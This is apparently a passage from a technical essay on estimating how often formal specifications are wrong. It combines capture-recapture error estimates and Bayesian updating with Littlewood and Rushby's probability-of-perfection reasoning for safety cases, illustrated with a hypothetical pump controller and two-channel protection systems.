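The review found 12 specification errors and the proof attempts exposed five. Three errors were common to both, so together they found 14. The usual method estimates the unknown cell by assuming independence, meaning that a proof attempt is as likely to expose an error the reviewer missed as one the reviewer found. The ratio of 3 to 9 in the top row should then also hold in the bottom row, so the 2 errors exposed only by proof attempts imply 6 that both methods missed, for a total of 20. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same total, 12 × 5 / 3 = 20. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) call this the Lincoln–Petersen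 estimate in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*.

With so few errors, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With the same totals for each method, an overlap of two errors instead of three would have given an estimate of 30, and an overlap of four would have given 15. El-Emam and Laitenberger prefer a formula by Chapman that corrects for small-sample bias. It gives 18.5 here, with a standard error of about 4.

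The Lincoln–Petersen estimate assumes that the reviewer found the same share of all specification errors as of those the proof attempts exposed. The reviewer found three of the five exposed errors, or 60 percent, so the 12 errors the reviewer found in all imply a total of 20. But the proof attempts could expose only disagreements between the two versions of a postcondition, and the nine errors in the upper right cell did not create a disagreement. A reviewer may be better or worse at noticing errors of that kind. If the reviewer caught 90 percent of them, there were ten, and the five exposed errors bring the total to 15. If the reviewer caught 30 percent, there were 30, for a total of 35.

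This matters for P(W | V) because the team eventually completed the proofs for all 300 puzzles, so any undiscovered errors must be of a kind those proofs cannot detect. If six remain, then 15 puzzles rather than nine had a completed proof about a wrong specification, and the rate rises from about 3 percent to 5 percent. The team then proved the programs correct, which should have exposed any remaining postcondition that rejected a right answer. Those attempts revealed only one more faulty puzzle. This is modest evidence that fewer than six errors remain, or that most of those remaining are specifications that are too weak.

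### How dependence biases the estimate

If the errors that one method catches are also easier for the other to catch, the two methods overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate of the total is too low. If each method tends to catch what the other misses, the estimate is too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, gives an example of the first problem. When the police and labour inspectors learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it too and records it as work-related, which increases the overlap between the official registers.

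Two inspectors can produce the same bias without communicating, because some errors are harder to see than others. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that uneven chances of capture alone create positive dependence. Suppose a specification has 20 easy errors and ten hard ones, and each of two reviewers finds 90 percent of the easy errors and 10 percent of the hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 19 errors, with about 16.3 in common, so the estimated total is 19 × 19 / 16.3, or about 22. Together the reviewers will have found about 22 different errors, so they would conclude that they had found practically everything, when about eight hard errors remained.

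The two AI agents in Ye and colleagues' audit may have had this problem. Their findings overlapped heavily, which could mean either that they were thorough or that both tended to miss the same things.

Experience with software inspections suggests that capture-recapture mostly underestimates the number of remaining faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that software development does not fully satisfy the method's assumptions and that the resulting estimates are too low (*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*). Walia and Carver (2008) tested several versions of the method on real requirements documents from a student project in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

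For the puzzles, the estimate could be too high or too low. The proof attempts and the reviewer checked for different things, which makes the overlap between their findings small and pushes the estimate up. But a misreading subtle enough to get into both versions of a postcondition may also be hard for a reviewer to notice, which pushes the estimate down.

More data from the same two methods would not determine how many errors both missed. El-Emam and Laitenberger express the degree of dependence as an odds ratio, which equals 1 under independence. The number of errors both methods missed is six times that ratio. A ratio of 3 would mean 18 undiscovered errors and a ratio of one-third would mean two, and both fit the observed counts of 3, 9 and 2 perfectly. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the general point that models that fit the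 data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, and it recommends giving no estimate when nobody can justify an assumption about the unobserved cases.

By that standard, the figure of 20 is more useful as a warning that 14 is probably too low than as a correction to plug into a formula. The method is more reliable for deciding whether to inspect again, because an estimate can be off by several defects and still support the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, with 1,000 inspections each, and judged each formula partly by how often it led to the right decision about a second inspection. Chapman's formula did better than the common practice of never inspecting twice.

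### Updating on a check of the controller

The owner also has evidence about the controller itself. Suppose the owner starts with a 20 percent probability that the specification is wrong, which is close to the estimates from the Dafny files and the repositories. An independent reviewer then checks the specification with a method that would expose 70 percent of wrong specifications, and finds no error.

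Imagine 100 such controllers. Twenty have a wrong specification, and the check exposes 14 of those, leaving six. The other 80 are right, and the check finds nothing wrong with them either, assuming it raises no false alarms. A clean result therefore leaves six wrong specifications out of 86, or 7 percent. If w is the starting probability and d is the fraction of wrong specifications that the check would expose, the general formula is

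w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w).

| Starting probability | After a check that would expose 10% | 57% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 60% | 57% | 39% | 31% | 13% |

The figure of 70 percent is for inspections of code, not requirements. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review which found that code inspections caught 57 percent of defects on average, and that the most likely value was 70 percent. Inspectors can compare code with a specification, but they have no earlier document to compare a requirement with. El-Emam and Laitenberger mention that companies often assign more inspectors to requirements for this reason.

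The inspection figures also count defects, whereas d counts wrong specifications. If a specification has three errors and a reviewer has an independent 70 percent chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 97 percent. If a specification has only one error, the two figures are the same.

The closest direct measurement comes from the 300 puzzles, where the reviewer found three of the five specification errors that proof attempts exposed. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that the reviewer catches such an error is 57 percent, with an interval from 22 to 88 percent, so the review could be almost anything from a weak check to a very good one.

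The owner could measure d by planting known errors in copies of the specification and counting how many the reviewer finds. The result would be more relevant than an average from other companies' code inspections, but people can plant only the errors they think of. If nobody at the site has thought about a closed valve, nobody will plant that error, and the measured d will be too high.

A single value of d also hides differences in how easily reviewers find each kind of error. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong specifications contain slips in translating the requirements into logic, and the other ten omit a requirement. A reviewer who finds nine of the slips and five of the omissions has found 70 percent overall, but five of the six that remain are omissions. A second reviewer with the same success rate for each kind of error would reduce the probability from 7 percent to about 3 percent, instead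 of the 2 percent that the formula gives if the owner reuses d = 0.7. The owner might learn more from closing a valve on the real pipework and watching the pump than from a second review.

Even the 3 percent estimate depends on the second reviewer not having the same blind spots as the first. Wang and colleagues had two people review the same 20 model-written specifications, and the two agreed on all of them and found the same two errors. In Ye and colleagues' audit, the second agent added only 15 percent to the defects that the better one had found.

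Finally, the owner must avoid counting the same evidence twice. If all the specifications in the reference class were reviewed before the auditors counted the errors, the class's error rate already reflects that review. An ordinary review of the controller's specification then only confirms that it belongs in the class. A better review than the others had would lower the probability further. Likewise, the completed proof is a good reason to lower a rate based on the repositories, but not one based on the Dafny files, which had already passed verification.

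### Retraction rates as a precedent

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, faced a similar problem with scientific safety reports. Such a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

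In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Cokol and colleagues had found a raw rate of 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. They also used a statistical model to estimate what the rate would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and got between 1 and 10 per 1,000. Ord and colleagues concluded that the chance of a flawed argument is probably above one in 1,000.

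This is a useful precedent for the owner. Retractions as a fraction of all papers are a base rate. The calculation also allows for undiscovered errors, and it uses a broad class openly because no narrow one exists. It has several weaknesses, most of which Ord and colleagues acknowledge:

- The correction for uneven scrutiny multiplies the raw rate by between 16 and 160, so the result depends more on the statistical model than on the count.
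- The papers are biomedical, but the main application is the safety of particle accelerators. Ord and colleagues accept that error rates may be lower in the hard sciences.
- Journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, which makes the rate too low. On the other hand, 38 percent of retractions from 1982 to 2002 were not due to unintentional errors, and a safety report by honest physicists belongs with the other 62 percent.
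- A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. Their corrected version still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

A specification that lets bad code pass does not always cause harm, just as a flawed safety argument for a collider does not mean that a disaster will follow. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. Audits of specifications do not measure the software equivalent, which is the probability of harm when a specification lets bad code pass.

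Audits are better evidence than retractions in one respect, because a journal retracts a paper only after somebody complains or investigates. But extrapolating from puzzles to pump controllers is at least as large an extrapolation as going from biomedicine to particle physics.

Ord and colleagues also suggest estimating the probability by separately considering the theory behind an argument, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For the controller, the theory is the physics of water in pipes, the model includes the specification and the assumptions about valves and gauges, and the calculation is the proof. Machine checking makes errors in the calculation unlikely, so most of the remaining doubt concerns the model.

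Small chances of error add up over many steps. Ord and colleagues note that one accelerator safety argument had around 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument has a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one, far more than the risk it was supposed to rule out. If the controller's proofs rely on 20 independent assumptions about the site, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 18 percent. This result gives little support to the starting figure of 20 percent, because the 1 percent is a guess, and a guess of 0.1 percent would have given 2 percent.

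Listing the assumptions is still worthwhile because someone at the site can check each one. For example, a plumber can find out whether a closed valve traps pressure, even though the owner may not know how often specifications are wrong in general.

### Which steps rest on data

| Step | Basis | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "wrong" | Judgement | 30%, 20% or 1% in the invented example |
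| Choosing the reference class | Judgement | 3% to 60% |
| Counting errors within the class | Data, plus the auditors' judgement about what is an error | 11% to 35% for the repositories |
| Choosing the prior | Judgement | 60% or 23% with three systems, 22% or 19% with 43 repositories |
| Correcting for undiscovered errors | Data on the overlap, judgement about independence | 3% or 5% for the puzzles |
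| Converting from one property to 20 | Judgement about how errors cluster | 3% to 60% for the puzzles |
| Updating on a clean check | Judgement, with some data on code inspections | 10% to 2%, as the check improves from 57% to 90% |

The data are most informative about the rate within a class, which is one of the smaller sources of uncertainty. Examining another 300 puzzles would narrow an interval that is already only four percentage points wide. Carefully auditing even 20 controllers would help this owner more, because the estimate would depend less on puzzles and repositories.

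The owner can still give an estimate if it states the assumptions. Suppose the owner starts with a 20 percent probability that the specification is wrong. If a check that would expose 70 percent of wrong specifications finds no error, that probability falls to about 7 percent. With the same check, starting from the puzzles' rate would give about 1 percent, and starting from the distributed systems' rate would give 31 percent. The 7 percent is a reasoned judgement, because nobody has measured that rate in pump controllers.

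## Using that probability in a safety assessment

The 7 percent that the pump controller's owner arrived at is the chance that a specification is wrong, so the owner cannot compare it directly with a safety target, which is a chance of failure per hour or per demand. Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, proposed connecting the two with the probability of perfection, which is an assessor's probability that the software has no fault that could ever cause a failure of the kind in question.

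### Why a wrong specification counts as imperfection

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) distinguishes perfection from correctness. Software is correct if it meets its stated requirements, and perfect if it never fails, however long people use it. Perfection therefore also depends on the requirements being right. If the pump controller satisfies all 20 of its proven properties but leaves the pump off when someone closes a valve, it is correct but not perfect.

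In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) judge perfection against the critical properties in the system's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. For the controller, one might be "the pump starts whenever the supply fails." They prefer these properties to the detailed software requirements, which they say are often wrong. A safety case can also state the wrong property, so their mathematics refers to the critical properties as they should have been. The assessor therefore has to allow for the chance that the documented properties are different.

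The probability of imperfection is still not quite P(W | V). IronFleet's servers ignored repeated requests even though their specification did not require it, so a program can behave well even when its specification is weak. A faulty compiler can also make a program imperfect when its specification is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a second review has reduced the chance of a wrong specification to 3 percent, that every program with a wrong specification is faulty, and that nothing else can go wrong. The controller's probability of perfection is then 97 percent.

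### From perfection to a chance of failure

Let p be the probability that the controller is fault-free, and let q be the chance that it fails on a randomly selected demand if it is faulty. A demand here is an occasion when the supply fails and the pump should start. The overall chance of failure, known as the probability of failure on demand (pfd), is

P(failure | fault-free) × p + P(failure | faulty) × (1 − p).

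The first term is zero because fault-free software does not fail, which leaves

pfd = (1 − p) × q.

If one supply failure in 100 comes from a closed valve that traps pressure in the line, q is 0.01 and the pfd is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. An assessor who cannot estimate q can set it to 1, as Rushby does for simplicity. This gives an upper bound of 0.03 on the pfd, which is safe but 100 times higher than 0.0003.

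A fault-free controller survives any number of demands. A faulty one survives each demand with probability 1 − q, so if the demands are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

The table compares this controller with one that certainly has faults and fails on 0.0003 of demands. Both have the same pfd.

| Demands | Controller that is 97% likely to be perfect | Controller that certainly has faults |
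|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 97.0% | 5.0% |

The chance of survival in the middle column never falls below p, however many demands there are. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, use this to explain why modest confidence that a system has no relevant fault can be worth more than a very low failure rate. In their example, a fleet of 400 airliners makes 3.6 million flights in 30 years. If a system fails once in 10 million flights on average, the fleet has only a 70 percent chance of avoiding a failure in that time. A 90 percent probability that the system has no relevant fault would guarantee at least a 90 percent chance.

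Testing is still useful because a high p doesn't show how badly a faulty system would behave. As Bertolino and Strigini point out, Ariane 5's guidance software had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and even one realistic test can expose a fault like that.

A record of failure-free demands also improves the prediction. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) combine p with this record and assume the least favourable q. If the controller has a 97 percent probability of perfection and has worked on 100 demands, its chance of surviving the next 1,000 is at least 97.8 percent. The worst case is a q of about 0.0025, which is low enough for a faulty controller to pass the first 100 demands but high enough to make a failure likely in the next 1,000.

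They think this explains how regulators can reasonably approve an airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights when the type may eventually make 100 million or more. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first few months of service, and experience from those months supports confidence in the next few. But the record has to count failures correctly. If the pump stays off when someone closes a valve and the log records "pressure normal, no action needed", the controller's failure is counted as a success.

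### Rushby's hazards and the weights he gives them

Rushby lists the main ways a formal verification could give false assurance and suggests how much each should contribute to an assessor's probability of imperfection.

| Hazard | What engineers can do about it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| They misunderstood the requirements or assumptions | Analyse them in the safety case | Left out of the calculation |
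| The formal specification contradicts itself | Show that some model satisfies it | None, since they can eliminate it |
| The formal specification is consistent but wrong | Try to prove expected consequences, or run the specification | Largest |
| The verification has gaps, such as between a model and the running code | Test the software on the real platform | Second |
| The proof tool accepts a false proof | Use a small or verified proof checker | A distant third |

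The top row is surprising because Rushby writes that misunderstood requirements seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He leaves them out because they are not specific to formal verification. He expects engineers to verify mainly small safety monitors and backups, whose requirements come directly from the safety case, and an error there would cast doubt on the whole system's certification.

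This is a reasonable way to divide the work between verification engineers and safety engineers, but it does not reduce the hazard. Under his definition, software built to the wrong requirements is imperfect. An assessor who uses only the weighted hazards will therefore overestimate the probability of perfection, unless another part of the safety case includes a number for wrong requirements.

For a backup system that needs a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, Rushby thinks an assessor could plausibly assign a probability of that order to errors in the formal statements, a similar one to gaps, and 10⁻⁵ or less to the proof tools. These add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twice the target, without counting misunderstood requirements.

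The ranking rests on what Rushby calls "personal experience". He offers some supporting evidence:

- Most of a group of specifications in Z, a formal notation, turned out to contain flaws when researchers analysed them with tools for the first time. This shows that unchecked specifications are unreliable, but says less about ones that have been through a proof.
- Other people found flaws in several of his own specifications, but none of the flaws invalidated a theorem he had claimed.
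- He knew of no false theorem that had escaped from a major verification system and been used elsewhere.

The later audits broadly support ranking specification errors first, although Fonseca and colleagues found three tool bugs and only two specification bugs in the distributed systems they studied. The audits do not support a rate of 10⁻⁴, because most of them found errors in 1 to 6 percent of specifications, 100 to 600 times that many. Careful safety engineers may do much better than the people who specified those puzzles and libraries, but auditors would have to examine about 30,000 comparable specifications and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 10⁻⁴.

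Littlewood and Rushby later gave a wider range for the probability of imperfection, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, and used 10⁻² in their main example. They acknowledged that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

### Asking certifiers or counting systems

Rushby and colleagues (2014) propose two ways to estimate p from people or records. Both concern DO-178C, the main guidance for civil aircraft software, which sets objectives that developers must meet.

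One way to estimate p is to ask certifiers about a hypothetical group of systems. For example, they could be asked how many of 100 systems that had met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for programmers to write code from them, so they are close to specifications as the term is used in this field. The other way is to count how many such systems have been used without ever failing in that way. The researchers planned to combine the answers for different groups of objectives into a value of p for DO-178C as a whole, then ask certifiers whether they found the theory plausible.

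Nobody seems to have published results from either experiment. Rushby's later work with Robin Bloomfield, discussed below, uses the same theory of certification but cites no such results. In 1998, Bertolino and Strigini had suggested that assessors estimate the probability of perfection from a company's similar past programs, or from how often a formal method had missed defects, but noted that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics.

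Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. Certifiers may know about failures that led to investigations, but they have no obvious way of knowing about faults that have never led to an investigation. Their estimates of the base rate would be informed opinions, and could be too high or too low.

Counting has a more predictable bias. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems have a flawed requirement that causes a failure once in a million flights, and that each system has made 100,000 flights. About nine of the ten will not have failed yet, so counting failures would put the share of fault-free systems at 99 percent when it is actually 90 percent. Even if 100 randomly chosen systems were all known to be free of such faults, the 95 percent upper limit on the fault rate would be about 3 percent. That would support the 3 percent in the pump example, but it is far too high to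 support 10⁻⁴.

### Adding a second channel

Engineers can reduce their dependence on any one program by adding a backup. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a primary channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired secondary channel. Either can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby developed their theory for systems like this, in which assessors can measure the reliability of the primary channel and may believe that the secondary channel is perfect.

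If both channels are complex, their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using B's probability of imperfection instead of its pfd. Their argument is short:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, so it cannot fail if B is perfect.
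2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. The chance of system failure is therefore no more than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection does not vary from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, so they can be multiplied.

If A's pfd is 0.0001 and B has a 0.03 probability of imperfection, the system's pfd is at most 0.0001 × 0.03 = 0.000003, or three failures in a million demands. A 3 percent chance that the specification is wrong can be acceptable in a backup, though it is far too high for a controller that has to meet such a target alone.

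### When both channels have the same wrong requirement

Suppose the site keeps its old controller as channel A and uses the verified one as channel B. Both start the pump when the gauge reads below 5 bar. In one supply failure in 100, a closed valve traps pressure and keeps the gauge from falling below 5 bar, so neither controller starts the pump. The system therefore fails on at least one demand in 100, over 3,000 times as often as calculated.

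The theorem still holds, but the numbers put into it were wrong. Channel A's pfd is actually at least 0.01, and channel B is certainly imperfect, so the correct bound is at least 0.01 × 1. The tests that gave A a pfd of 0.0001 must have left out closed valves or treated the silent controller as correct, and the 3 percent for B was estimated before anyone knew about the shared error.

Similarly, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the aircraft's two fuel-control computers, the one rated "healthiest" could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the flight warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which was in the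 requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

They allow for shared errors by adding a term C, the probability that both channels have a common fault. They assume that such a fault makes the system fail on every demand, so the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect),

where the last two probabilities assume that there is no common fault. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, giving about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C, and making either channel better cannot bring the total below C.

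They think C could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, because both channels share only the top-level safety requirements, which engineers examine closely. They chose a more conservative 10⁻⁵, borrowed from a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause failures. That limit is a judgement about how much anyone should claim and is not based on a count of shared requirements errors. If a third of the 3 percent doubt about the pump controller concerns requirements that both channels share, C is 0.01, and the bound rises from 0.000003 to just over 0.01. If the shared error matters on only one demand in 100, the bound is about 0.0001, still more than 30 times the original.

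Another incident raises the question of which number should account for a wrong property. In 1997, the main instrument displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 went blank while the pilots were recovering from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. It triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as its designers required, but they had chosen a poor sign of a bus failure.

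Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a question of reliability, not as imperfection in the monitor. They reason that a measurable property, such as "the roll rate is above 40 degrees per second", may match the event of interest on some occasions and not others. By that reasoning, the gap between "the pressure is low" and "the supply is off" would also be a question of reliability, although their broader definition of perfection seems to cover it. Either approach can work if the assessor includes the closed valve exactly once. The danger is that the verification team leaves it to the people assessing the sensors, who assume that the proof covers it.

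### When beliefs about the two channels are dependent

The assessor does not know either channel's true probability of failure, and evidence about one channel can change beliefs about the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor has reason to doubt B as well. Multiplying the average estimates for the two channels then underestimates the probability that both channels fail.

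For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements:

| | A's pfd | B's probability of imperfection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements misunderstood (1%) | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Requirements understood (99%) | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| Average | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.00005 |

The averages for A and B are the same as before, but the average product is about 17 times the 0.000003 you get by multiplying them. Almost all of the average product comes from the 1 percent chance of a misunderstanding.

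Littlewood and Rushby recognized this problem, and C is their main answer to it. They argue that beliefs about the channels should be dependent only because of concern about something the channels share, so a sufficiently cautious C should account for the dependence. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later developed a method they describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which needs no assumption about dependence. For example, if the owner is 95 percent confident that A's pfd is below 0.0001 and 90 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.03, the owner can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's pfd is below 0.000003.

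The remaining 15 percent is a problem for anyone who needs a single number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who has a doubt x that a pfd is below y and is unwilling to say anything more. The worst case consistent with this is that the pfd equals y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so the chance of failure on a random demand could be as high as

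x + y − xy.

For the two channels, x is 0.15 and y is 0.000003, so the worst case is about 0.15. Even 99 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ guarantees a pfd no better than about 0.01. Reducing the doubt therefore lowers the worst case much more here than making the claim stronger.

These conservative methods can also make testing look useless. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) recall their earlier finding that, in the worst case, even an unlimited run of successful tests does not increase confidence that a program is perfect. The program could always have a fault too rare for the tests to reveal.

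Their solution is to replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a pfd no higher than some tiny number ε. If a reactor will need its protection system about 100 times in its life, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives roughly a 99 percent chance that the system never fails. Let a be A's pfd and b the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The bound becomes

ε(1 − b) + ab.

If a is 0.0001 and b is 0.03, an ε of 10⁻⁷ raises the bound only slightly, to about 0.0000031. An ε of 10⁻⁴ raises it to 0.0001, which is no better than A alone, so a two-channel system needs a much smaller ε than one based on the reactor's lifetime. The advantage of using quasi-perfection is that successful tests can count as evidence for it, and for some values Zhao and colleagues get less pessimistic bounds than before.

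*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this worst-case reasoning by deriving the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of possible assumptions. None of this work helps if the testers share the developers' mistake about what counts as a failure, because they would then record a failure, such as a closed valve, as a success.

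### How Assurance 2.0 handles such doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some critical property, and a safety case is one kind. Bloomfield and Rushby presented a stricter way of building assurance cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they say assessors should establish that the argument is logically sound before assigning it a probability. They require that no credible doubt remain that could change the decision.

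They separate a measurement from what it is supposed to show. "We performed a requirements review" is a claim about something measured. Inferring the useful claim, "the requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour", needs its own justification. If a plumber objects that a closed valve can trap pressure, the assessor attaches the objection to the argument as a "defeater". The affected claim then counts as unsupported until somebody refutes the objection, changes the system or accepts the doubt as a small residual risk.

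Counting defeaters does not give the probability that a specification is wrong. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total, so an argument with nine of ten resolved would score 9|10. The score counts only defeaters that someone has identified, so an argument could score 10|10 even if nobody had thought about closed valves.

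Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors leave a residual doubt out of the main calculation if its likelihood, combined with its worst consequence, is below an agreed threshold. They give human tracing of requirements as one source of such doubts, because people make mistakes. To decide whether a doubt about the specification is small enough, assessors need at least a rough estimate of P(W | V). A 7 percent chance that the pump might not start in a fire would probably be too large, so the owner would have to reduce it, perhaps by adding a flow sensor.

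Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the latest version of the method, replaces their earlier rules for calculating confidence with rules that depend on how the supporting claims work together. If testing leaves a 5 percent doubt and an independent static analysis leaves a 10 percent doubt, together they leave 0.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5 percent confidence by the confidence in a "sideclaim", a condition that the reasoning depends on, such as the two methods being different enough. If confidence in that condition is 90 percent, overall confidence is just under 90 percent, and improving the two methods cannot raise it above 90.

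This helps with missing requirements. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 older methods for calculating confidence. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 percent. Under the new method, the completeness of the hazard list is a sideclaim, so the calculated confidence would fall to almost zero. Bloomfield and Rushby would already have rejected the argument as unsound.

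The method still needs someone to supply the starting probabilities. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples models how testing, the specification and the system's true quality depend on one another. It assumes the specification has a 99 percent chance of being correct. The system has a 99 percent chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 50 percent chance if it is not. Before testing, the chance that the system is incorrect is therefore about 1.5 percent. If the specification had a 7 percent chance of being wrong, as the pump owner estimated, the chance that the system is incorrect would be 4.4 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby say their numbers were "plucked from the air" and that the relationships between them matter more than the values.

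They also recommend considering how bad things could be if the whole argument is wrong, with a formula of the same form as the one Ord and colleagues used for scientific safety reports. Suppose the owner's argument puts the chance of failure at one in a million demands if it is sound. If there is a 3 percent chance that the specification is wrong, and a controller with a wrong specification fails on one demand in 100, the total is

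0.97 × 0.000001 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003,

about 300 times the figure in the argument. Making the rest of the system ten times safer would hardly change this total, but halving the chance of a wrong specification would nearly halve it.
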